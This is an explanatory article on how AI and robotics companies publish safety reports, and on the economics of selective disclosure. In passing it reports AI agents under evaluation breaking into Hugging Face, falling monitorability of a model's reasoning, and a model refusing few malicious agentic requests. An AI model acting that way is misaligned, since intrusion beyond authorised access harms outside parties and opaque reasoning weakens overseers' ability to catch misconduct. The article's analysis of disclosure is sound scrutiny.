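# Transparency versus public relations in self-published safety reports by AI and robotics companies

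## What self-published safety reports are and what candour in them would mean

A self-published safety report is a company's public account of how safe its own product is. Developers of AI models, operators of driverless taxis and makers of robots all issue them, usually on their own websites and often on their own timetable. The reports range from a single web page to hundreds of pages of test results. In every case, the company that sells the product also chooses which results to publish and writes the conclusions. It may be unable to both inform people and reassure them.

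### Five kinds of document

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report that an AI developer publishes with a new model, giving test results, known risks and safeguards. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it released the model. The card opens with seven points about safety, most of them good news. For instance, OpenAI found Astra harder to trick into giving harmful help than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within the limits of what it was authorised to do. One point is plainly bad news, a fall in Astra's monitorability, which is how well people can catch misconduct by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Alongside OpenAI's own tests, the card has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private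 testing organisation. By the end of September, OpenAI had logged six amendments to the card, one of which corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark that the company had misconfigured.

A safety dashboard is a web page on which a company posts safety figures about its own product and periodically updates them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on its Safety Impact page, where it reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. On its page for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that drives while the owner watches the road, Tesla uses data from its own cars for its side of the comparison. OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025, when, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, it and its competitors were facing accusations of neglecting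 safety. OpenAI described the contents of the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) as a snapshot and a subset of its evaluations. Dashboards report past results. Waymo uses a separate document, its safety case, to decide whether a version of its software is safe enough to release, and later checks that decision against the crash figures.

A safety framework sets out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a developer will apply at each. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to add safeguards even for use inside the company. But companies can also change the thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026),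 issued under its own framework, describes changes since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

Driverless vehicle companies can publish a voluntary safety self-assessment. In 2017 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited them to explain in any format how they handle twelve safety topics, from crashworthiness to data recording. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), 27 of the 59 companies the agency had identified had done so, and it knew of none that had updated the full document. NHTSA keeps an index of the assessments, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, with a note that a listing is not an endorsement. It has removed nine dead links from the index, including those for Uber and Argo AI.

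The last type is the incident report, a company's description of something that went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI published its account in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Companies choose whether to publish such reports, whereas NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 legally requires them to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance to the American regulator.

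### Who approves them, and who reads them

The company decides the final text in all five cases. Outsiders may supply a section, as the UK institute did, or review the method, as journal referees did for the papers behind Waymo's dashboard. Some developers describe how they reach the decision that the document accompanies. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a section on the company's release process and how it determines the model's safety level. NHTSA's *Paperwork Reduction Act Statement for the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* leaves writing and submitting the self-assessments to each company's discretion and estimates the work at about 600 hours.

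Safety reports have several kinds of readers. Waymo named riders, communities, government officials and researchers as the audience for its dashboard when it launched. State officials told NHTSA that they would use the self-assessments to judge the safety of driverless vehicles on their roads, and some states may consider them when issuing permits. Engineers at OpenAI use the evaluations in its system cards when they decide whether to deploy a model. Customers read about safety in marketing material, such as OpenAI's November 2026 launch post *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, where the section on safety and alignment comes just before the one on prices. Investors can rely on analysts to read the reports. The day after Astra's release, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), a note on the model's market impact, reported both its benchmark wins and the decline in monitorability.

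Anything a company publishes reaches all its audiences at once, even if it writes a separate document for each. Disclosing a limitation may help an engineer but alarm a customer, and a claim written to calm customers may end up in a permit file. NHTSA openly provides for promotional use of the self-assessment. It lists public trust, acceptance and confidence among the official purposes, and says that the document gives companies a chance to "showcase" their approach without revealing proprietary technology.

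### Levels, exposure and rates

The standards body SAE International publishes a scale that grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, or driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human must supervise, as with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). At Level 4, or driverless operation, the vehicle drives itself within set conditions, without human supervision, as Waymo's taxis do. A Level 2 crash figure therefore reflects both the system and its driver, since an alert driver may have prevented crashes that the system would have caused. NHTSA's index covers only Levels 3 to 5, so it omits Level 2 products.

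An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, which is the amount of use during which something could have gone wrong, such as miles driven or hours worked. A fleet that grows quickly can have more crashes every year while its rate falls, so it is hard to judge safety from the number of crashes alone.

Crash rates can mislead, and Waymo explains one way clearly. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is 0.5 crashes per 100 miles driven, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless fleet counts only its own miles and vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which gives 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million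 miles.

Reporting miles per crash instead of crashes per mile is also misleading. Going from 750,000 miles per crash to a million looks like the same gain as going from 250,000 to 500,000, but the first change cuts crashes per mile by 25% and the second by 50%.

### A robot maker with five results

Imagine a company that makes robots to bring goods to human order pickers in warehouses. At the end of the year it has five results, all invented for this example.

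| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Injuries to pickers, all sites | 9 in 3 million working hours (3 per million), against 6 per million the year before |
| Injuries at the one site where robots and pickers share aisles | 4 in 0.4 million hours (10 per million) |
| Injuries in warehouses without robots | 5 per million hours across all jobs; 2 per million among order pickers |
| Emergency stop | worked in 996 of 1,000 trials |
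| Detecting a person | standing, 999 of 1,000 trials; kneeling, 910 of 1,000 |

If the company announces three injuries, it has made a false statement, and anyone with the injury log can refute it.

If the injury rate is 3 among order pickers who work with a company's robots and 5 in warehouses without robots, the company can announce 40% fewer injuries. That figure is correctly calculated but misleading, because the 5 includes people who load trucks, which is dangerous work that doesn't involve the robots. The rate among order pickers without robots is 2, so pickers who work with robots are injured 50% more often. A careful reader could catch this if the company says where the 5 came from.

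Now suppose it publishes only the halved injury rate and the emergency stop result. Both statements are true and both comparisons are fair, but a customer planning to let robots and people share aisles will draw the wrong conclusion, because the two results that bear on that plan are missing. This is selective disclosure, which means publishing true results while leaving out others that would change the reader's conclusion. It is the hardest of the three to detect because nothing on the page is wrong.

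A candid report would give all five results, with the hours behind each rate and both comparison figures. It could still include good news. Without the site with shared aisles, the robots' record is 5 injuries in 2.6 million hours, or 1.9 per million, about the same as for pickers without robots. The company may also leave out its circuit diagrams, because readers don't need them to judge the danger.

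### Four questions to put to any report

An outsider seldom has the equivalent of that table. What an outsider can do is ask how the published figures came about.

- Would a bad result have appeared? The best sign is a rule, fixed before the results came in, that forces them out. The Standing General Order works that way for crashes. A self-assessment that a company writes once and never updates does not, because a crash the following year has no place to go. A bad result can also be missing because the test could not have produced one. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper of November 2026 in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

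- Are the data complete? Gaps can flatter either side of a comparison. Waymo must report even minor contact, whereas by NHTSA's estimate the police never hear of 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes among human drivers. Edits after publication matter as well. OpenAI removed a comparison plot from the Astra card to reduce confusion, by its own explanation, and a reader can know that the plot existed only because the company keeps a change log.

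- Is the comparison like with like? The robot maker's 40% fails here. So can a company's comparison with its own past: OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that its tests and graders change, and that readers should not generally treat scores in older cards as directly comparable with the new ones.

- Does anyone outside the company hold the record? For Waymo the answer is half yes. Its crash reports sit with NHTSA, and Waymo publishes their identification numbers so that researchers can look them up. The miles come from Waymo, which has itself urged the regulator to collect them. For Tesla's comparison of its own cars with and without the system, both the collisions and the miles come from Tesla.

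The last question has already caused disagreement about the self-assessments. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, complained to NHTSA that the format does not ask companies how they will share data that could "validate or contradict safety claims". The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted the assessments to be compulsory and wanted NHTSA to evaluate them continuously. NHTSA replied that it was only renewing an existing programme and left the contents unchanged.

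### Why good and bad figures settle little

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That figure is good publicity, but a safe product would also produce it, so the figure alone cannot show spin. Wording is not a reliable sign of spin either. Tesla lists limitations that may push its estimate of the US average up or down, and in the next sentence calls the safety benefit "clear and undeniable", arguing that the comparison within its own fleet shows it. Neither the caveats nor the confident wording settles whether the claim is true.

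Bad news in a safety report also needs to be read with caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, when working as an agent, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model the company evaluated. This is some evidence of candour, since a company intent on looking good would have left it out. But companies have other reasons to publish such findings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, one of Zvi Mowshowitz's regular reviews of these documents, praises OpenAI for stating plainly that its November 2026 model had crossed a threshold for AI self-improvement, but also remarks that a lot of material has to be in a card in case something goes wrong. Some admissions probably help sales too, since a model described as dangerously good at hacking also sounds very capable.

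A report can also disclose unwelcome results and still reach a doubtful judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz accepted the company's ruling on biological weapons and, tentatively, its rating of misalignment risk as low. He rejected its decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research. Days earlier METR, an outside evaluator, had estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model, although Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in capability. Anthropic's September card had used a sustained doubling as its yardstick, so METR's central figure is just below it and its upper figure well above. Anthropic compared its own internal measures with that yardstick.

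## Why companies disclose some safety data and hold back the rest: the economic theory

If the imaginary robot maker published only its two best results, customers might assume the other three were bad, because they know that companies like to publish good news. A company that expects this has a reason to publish all its results. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions this pressure leads companies to disclose everything. Other economists then relaxed the conditions, and each change allows a different kind of nondisclosure.

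### How silence unravels

Suppose many companies sell similar products. Each product has a safety score from 0 to 100, and every score is equally common. A company knows its own score and can publish it or say nothing. Customers pay more for a product they believe is safer, so every company wants customers to believe its score is as high as possible.

If safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and no company publishes its score, customers assume every product has the average score, 50. A company with a score of 80 is underrated by 30 points, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 50. The silent companies now have scores between 0 and 50, so customers assume each scores 25. A company with a score of 40 now gains by publishing too. The next average is 12.5. Each round halves the range, and after seven rounds only companies with scores below 1 are still silent.

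If every company below some score T stays silent, customers value the silent companies at their average, T/2. A company just under T could then nearly double the value customers assign it by publishing, so no silent group can last, however low T is. In the Stanford lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith makes the same argument about students who decide whether to reveal their grades.

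Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used boxes of apples to show what buyers can infer from a seller's label. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller may leave it unlabeled or write a label that is true but vague. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. A safety claim such as "at least as safe as last year's model" can be read the same way, as meaning only as safe as last year's. Grossman's seller has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again, so the result doesn't depend on rivalry or reputation. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport it.

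Both arguments rest on four conditions:

- Customers can check whatever the company publishes.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Customers know that the company has the figure.
- Customers are sceptical, and assume the worst when a figure is missing.

### When customers cannot check the claim

If nobody could check a score, every company would claim 100 and customers would learn nothing. Grossman proposes warranties for claims that are too expensive to check. A buyer can't inspect how well a car was built but can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay when it does.

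If a robot injures someone in 1% of warehouses each year, and each injury costs the warehouse $100,000, a promise to cover that cost is worth $1,000 a year per warehouse. For a robot with a 5% injury rate, the same promise costs its maker $5,000. In Grossman's model, even the maker of the more dangerous robot offers a full warranty, because buyers would infer from a partial one that the maker expects to pay often. Fully insured buyers no longer need to know the injury rate. Grossman was surprised that sellers don't use warranties more. But a warranty protects the buyer, and a driverless car can hit someone who never bought anything.

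### When publishing has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure. The cost could be the expense of producing and verifying the figure, or the harm done when competitors learn from it. Suppose it is worth 10 points. A company with a score of T that publishes ends up with T − 10. If it stays silent, customers give it the average of all silent companies, T/2. The company at the threshold is indifferent between the two:

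T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20.

A company with a score of 25 publishes because that nets it 15, while staying quiet would get it 10. A company with a score of 15 stays quiet because publishing would net it only 5. Customers are right that silent companies average 10, but they can't tell a company that scored 2 from one that scored 18. The threshold for publishing is always twice the cost, and no company publishes once the cost reaches 50 points.

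More precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises a later result of Verrecchia's that a company loses more by withholding information when that information is more precise. By that logic, a robotaxi operator should find it harder to withhold a crash rate based on 100 million miles than one based on a small pilot.

A common criticism of the model, which Smith mentions, is that it assumes disclosure costs the same whatever the news. That is probably untrue of safety data. A bad figure is more expensive to publish because an injured person's lawyer can quote it, and good news can be costly if it helps competitors. In the slides, Smith distinguishes good news about one company's own technology, which discourages competitors and so tends to come out, from good news about a whole market, which attracts them. A robot maker would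 want to disclose that its own sensors are unusually reliable, but it might not want to disclose that a cheap change makes any robot safer.

### When nobody knows whether the figure exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't be sure the managers have the information. A company that never ran a test can't prove it, so a company with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no result.

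Take 200 companies. Half have no score to publish, though their products would average 50. The other half have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publish only those above T. The silent group then consists of the 100 companies without data plus T companies with low scores, whose average is T/2. Customers value everyone in the group at the group's average, and a company at the threshold is indifferent when its own score equals that average:

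T = (100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T)

Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T is about 41.4. The 41 or so companies that hide a score average about 21, but customers estimate their scores at 41. The hiding also lowers customers' estimate for companies that really have no data from 50 to 41.

Even a small doubt about whether a company has data lets it hide low scores. If customers think there is a 10% chance that the company has no data, it withholds scores below about 24. At 1%, it still withholds scores below about 9.

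Tests that are sometimes inconclusive have the same effect. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who announces good test results and says nothing about bad ones. When the seller is silent, buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive.

According to Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, outsiders can infer that managers withheld information if investors learn bad news independently and the managers then release data showing that things are less bad than investors feared. Suppose a company's score is 30 but customers believe it is 41. A leak then persuades them that it is probably about 15. The company now gains by publishing the 30, but if the result predates the leak, publishing it shows that the company had been withholding it.

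### When some customers are not sceptical

Many people who look at a safety page are shoppers, who may not make the effort to be sceptical. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and companies that score below a threshold T stay silent. Half of readers assume that a silent company is average, at 50, while the other half work out that silent companies average T/2. If a company cares about the mean of the two opinions, then T = (50 + T/2)/2, which gives about 33. So about a third of companies stay silent even though publishing is free and everyone knows they have the data. The sceptics alone can't make these companies publish, because the companies gain more from silence with the trusting half than they lose with the sceptics.

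### Choosing among many measures

A single score is easier to police than a real safety record, which contains many measures. Suppose a company compares its product with an equally safe rival on ten independent measures, and chance alone gives a 5% probability on each that the company's product will look significantly better. The probability of at least one favourable result to publish is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty measures it is about 64%. Real safety measures overlap, since the same crash can count as an injury and as an airbag deployment, and this lowers the probability. Splitting the data by city, speed or time of day creates more measures and raises it.

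Milgrom studied a version of this problem in which the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that every missing fact is no better than the worst one shown, and so isn't fooled.

This defence works only if readers know how many facts there are. Suppose a product's ten results are spread evenly from 9 to 91, with an average of 50, and the company publishes the top three: 73, 82 and 91. A reader who takes these as the whole record puts the average at 82. A reader who knows there are ten results assumes that the other seven lie below 73, at about 36 on average, and correctly estimates the overall average at 50. A reader who believes there are five results estimates 64. OpenAI describes its evaluations hub as a subset of its tests, which is a useful warning, but readers can correct for the missing results only if they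 know the size of the full set.

### Why punishing half-truths can produce silence

Greater pressure against publishing only good results can make some companies disclose less. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) modelled this for environmental reports in *Greenwash*, where an activist group may audit a company and penalise it for disclosing the positive but not the negative side of its record.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a company might publish only some of its results. A company has tested its product on two measures and got one good result, worth 100 points, and one bad result, worth 0. Readers think there is a 50% chance that it ran any given test. If it publishes only the good result, it faces an expected penalty of 30 points, for example from a 50% chance of an audit that deducts 60. The table shows what each choice is worth to two such companies after readers have adjusted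 to how companies behave. Readers expect 80% of the first company's results to be good, and 30% of the second's.

| Company | Publish both | Publish only the good result | Publish neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reputation, no penalty | 50 | 83 | 67 |
| Good reputation, penalty | 50 | 60 | 64 |
| Poor reputation, no penalty | 50 | 59 | 18 |
| Poor reputation, penalty | 50 | 35 | 18 |

Without the penalty, both companies publish only the good result. With it, the company with a poor reputation publishes everything, because publishing nothing would confirm people's low opinion of it. The company with a good reputation publishes nothing and relies on that reputation. The audit eliminates half-truths from both companies, but readers no longer see the one result the reputable company would have published without it.

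Reputation also affects disclosure in Lyon and Maxwell's published model, but disclosure does not simply rise or fall with a company's expected performance. They also found that environmental management systems, the internal procedures companies use to track their impact, discourage unsustainable companies from greenwashing. One plausible reason is that a company with such a system can't easily claim to have no data. If AI and robotics companies were penalized for misleading safety dashboards but had no duty to publish one, some might take theirs down.

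### Evidence from environmental reports

Researchers have looked for this behaviour in what companies publish about pollution. Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash*, describe companies that respond to pressure by disclosing relatively benign impacts, which makes them look transparent while hiding their true performance. In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016), researchers summarise their own study, which measures selective disclosure by which environmental indicators a company leaves out. A company could score well on a simple count of published figures by disclosing many minor ones. The study's results suggest that scrutiny by civil society and the spread of global norms of transparency strongly affect how selectively companies disclose.

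Pressure can also lead companies to exaggerate. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, on Thomas Lyon's research into companies that exaggerate or understate their environmental record, reports that growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to greenwash. Robotaxi operators often fit both descriptions, but this association was found in environmental reports and may not hold for safety. Lyon told Princeton Alumni Weekly that he had expected greenwashing to decline, but instead saw an explosion of it.

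### What to expect from a safety dashboard

Publishing a figure on a web page costs almost nothing, although the figure itself may help competitors or lawyers. Companies also almost certainly have the most basic numbers. A robotaxi operator knows how many miles its cars have driven and how often they have crashed, because it can't run the business otherwise. If it leaves out such a number, Dye's explanation doesn't apply, and readers have reason to suspect that the figure is bad or would help competitors or lawyers. An AI developer may not have run a particular test, so a missing result is weaker evidence of either. In finance, Smith similarly argues that disclosure costs are the likelier explanation when companies redact contracts they plainly have, while Dye's model fits drug trials, because outsiders don't know when the results arrive.

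Of the theory's conditions for full disclosure, dashboards most clearly fail the one that readers know what the company has measured. In Milgrom's proof, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but outsiders can't verify that for a dashboard. They can look up Waymo's crash reports at the regulator, which makes it hard to omit a crash, but they can't count the ways of breaking down and comparing the data that any operator tried before choosing which to post. The theory therefore gives readers a reason to look for a list of measures that the company fixed in advance, and to be wary when a measure disappears between updates.

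The simple models fit less well when companies volunteer bad news, as Anthropic did with the refusal rate of Claude Opus 5.5. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and that these models can't explain how often they forecast it. The models assume a company cares only about what people think of it today. But a company may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear a lawsuit if it waits. Either motive would lead it to publish some results below the thresholds calculated above and withhold others.

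Grossman argued that when the law makes sellers of new shares reveal every material fact, they protect themselves from lawsuits by disclosing an enormous amount of information, some of it irrelevant. Buyers then have to pay to interpret it, and the disclosures may no longer show which sellers are good.

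## What AI developers publish and omit: studies that score their documents

Companies rarely publish a full list of what they have measured, but outsiders can check every company's documents against their own list of questions. A group of academics has done this for AI developers since 2023, and a nonprofit and a research firm have made their own assessments. These studies show which subjects companies avoid, but they mostly do not test whether published figures are right.

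### A hundred questions for thirteen companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 questions, each worth one point. Thirty-four questions concern what went into a company's flagship model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The last 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

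The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports that answered the questions one by one. Seven others declined, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies' reasons included that the team was too busy and that the company did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers then used websites, model cards and papers to write reports for six companies that they considered significant but that had not written their own.

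Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. They settled the rest by discussion and sent every company its scores. Companies then clarified or added information on about 19 questions each, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points.

For the six companies that wrote nothing, the researchers also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant material that people had missed on 13 questions per company, and people found material that the agent had missed on 8. The researchers used both sets of findings, but a zero for one of these companies may still only mean that nobody found the document.

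### What the companies left out

The average score was 41. The table gives each company's total, its change since the 2024 edition, and its points on the ten questions about the model's risks and safeguards.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Change since 2024 | Risks and safeguards (of 10) | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | 9 | company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | 4 | company |
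| AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 | 6 | company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 7 | researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 3 | company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | 5 | company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 7 | company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new | 2 | researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 1 | company |
| Alibaba | 26 | new | 0 | researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | 1 | researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | new | 0 | researchers |
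| xAI | 14 | new | 0 | researchers |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) lists four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the models' impact on society. Companies earned 15% of the available points on the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. They earned 25% on usage, 26% on computing power and 29% on impact, but 69% on release practices and 69% on acceptable use policies.

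Some companies openly say they are withholding information, as Amazon did on 33 questions and Google on 30. Google argued that exact figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Verrecchia modelled this kind of costly disclosure. Copyright lawsuits give companies a similar reason to keep quiet about training data.

But IBM answered every question about what went into its model, including the cost, which it put at $10 million. Disclosure may be easier for IBM because its model is small. Wan and colleagues note that the developers thought to use the most computing power were the least open about how much they used.

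Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Nine listed the risks they had considered, and three showed how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities because those results help to sell a model, whereas risk results may help people to sue.

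A company's total score is a poor guide to how much it publishes about safety. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, has twice OpenAI's total but fewer points on risks and safeguards. Selling to businesses does seem to go with openness in general, since the four companies that mainly do so average 68 and the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers average 30. This fits the theory that sceptical customers force disclosure, because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and so has reason to ask questions. But the first group has only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

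### Why the average fell

Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average score fell 17 points from its 2024 level of 58. Three changes in method explain much of the drop.

- The companies changed. The four newcomers average 21.5, and without them the 2025 average would be 49. The nine companies that appear in both years lost five or six points on average, about a third of the headline fall.

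- The questions changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were reworked versions of old ones. Some became harder. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model to have.

- The authors of some reports changed. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024, but the researchers wrote them in 2025. Mistral's fall, from 55 to 18, was the largest of all. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years lost less than two points on average, because gains by IBM and Writer nearly made up for the losses at Meta, OpenAI and the others.

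The earlier rise was also partly due to a change in method. The average was 37 in 2023, when the researchers scored only what they could find in public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 questions, but the researchers asked companies for reports, and the companies made new information public on about 17 questions each.

Comparing companies' answers on the same subject gives the best evidence that some became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, partly because it published a technical report for Llama 2, which listed the behaviours it restricted, but none for Llama 4. A few companies clearly withdrew information, but the evidence for a decline across the industry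 is much weaker than the 17-point drop suggests.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan and colleagues published it in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no points. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas.

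Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI followed with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small differences mean little, since the institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

Eight developers appear in both indexes, and both put Anthropic first and xAI and Mistral near the bottom. The exception is DeepSeek, which ranks fourth of the eight in the Transparency Index, helped by what it disclosed about its computing power, but seventh in the Safety Index, where the panel failed it on risk assessment. A company can be fairly open about how it built a model and still publish little about the harm the model might do.

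The panel also examined safety frameworks, which differ considerably among the five companies that have one. Reviewers found that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so a reader can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, which a reader would miss by seeing only the current version of a framework.

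No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute examined. These controlled experiments measure how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm.

The grades cover more than disclosure. Indicators in the information sharing area include whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could publish all its test results and still do badly on the second indicator.

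The experts also had to decide how to interpret missing information. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published little about whistleblower protection, and there were no reports of retaliation there. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted the lack of reported retaliation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much such differences affected the averages.

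The institute acknowledges its largest limitation, which is that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The "current harms" area is a partial exception because it draws on safety benchmarks from outside groups and on documented incidents. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for instance, lost credit there over lawsuits about self-harm and deaths.

The Future of Life Institute's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence up to November 8, 2025, so it missed four major models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers release models so often that any graded list is partly out of date when it appears.

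### Counting documents

According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found a published safety result that it could tie to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). Nine of those results (1.1% of all releases) were available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

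SemiAnalysis counted only test results, such as those for harmful output, privacy or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It did not count general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. This rule is sensible because readers can't use a claim like "we tested this model extensively". But the count gives minor variants the same weight as flagship models, and most of the 857 releases from nine companies were probably not flagships. SemiAnalysis also gives no comparable figure for American developers, so the count can't show that Chinese companies publish less than American ones. It does support the narrower finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results on all three of the main dangerous capabilities: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

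SemiAnalysis warned that the companies could have tested their models privately. This is a serious possibility in China, where the law requires some companies to complete security assessments before they offer a service to the public, and regulators may see results that customers never do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, also runs its own tests. ChinAI's translated account, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), describes an invitation for companies to register their models for testing in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. But such tests may not cover the most extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses those risks.

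Safety documents can also be counted for driverless vehicles, where fewer than half of the companies that NHTSA had identified had published a safety self-assessment. But the count doesn't measure the documents' quality, and because they are free-form, anyone scoring them would first have to write the scoring questions.

### Reports that come late or never

A safety report is most useful before people start to rely on the product. In 2025 several large developers published theirs late or not at all. Google was significantly late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

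A late report is no help to early users, but it eventually gives outsiders something to check. By contrast, OpenAI used a category that it applies itself to decide not to publish a card for GPT-4.1, so readers can't tell whether the missing card means low risk or a loose definition of low risk.

By 2026 some companies were publishing safety reports on the day of launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and laws in California and the European Union now require some transparency about the risks of the most advanced models. But a report published at launch can still come after employees have started using the model. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies on how outside testing related to internal use of their models, only OpenAI disclosed this, saying that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. During that period, an agent with access to company systems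 can do damage before any customer uses it.

### What earns a point

The Transparency Index awards a point for disclosing a result, regardless of what the result is. For the question about risk tests, IBM listed scores for seven kinds of harm, from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. IBM would have earned the same point for much worse scores, or for incorrect ones if nobody had noticed the errors. Its score of 95 on the index is therefore strong evidence that the company answers questions but only weak evidence that its model is safe.

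Companies can also learn to write answers that earn points. For the 2025 edition, the researchers gave companies a sample answer to every question for the first time, and almost every IBM answer follows the sample's format. This makes answers easier to compare, but some of IBM's 31-point gain may reflect the care it took in filling out the form. Still, a figure such as the cost of its model is new information regardless of format.

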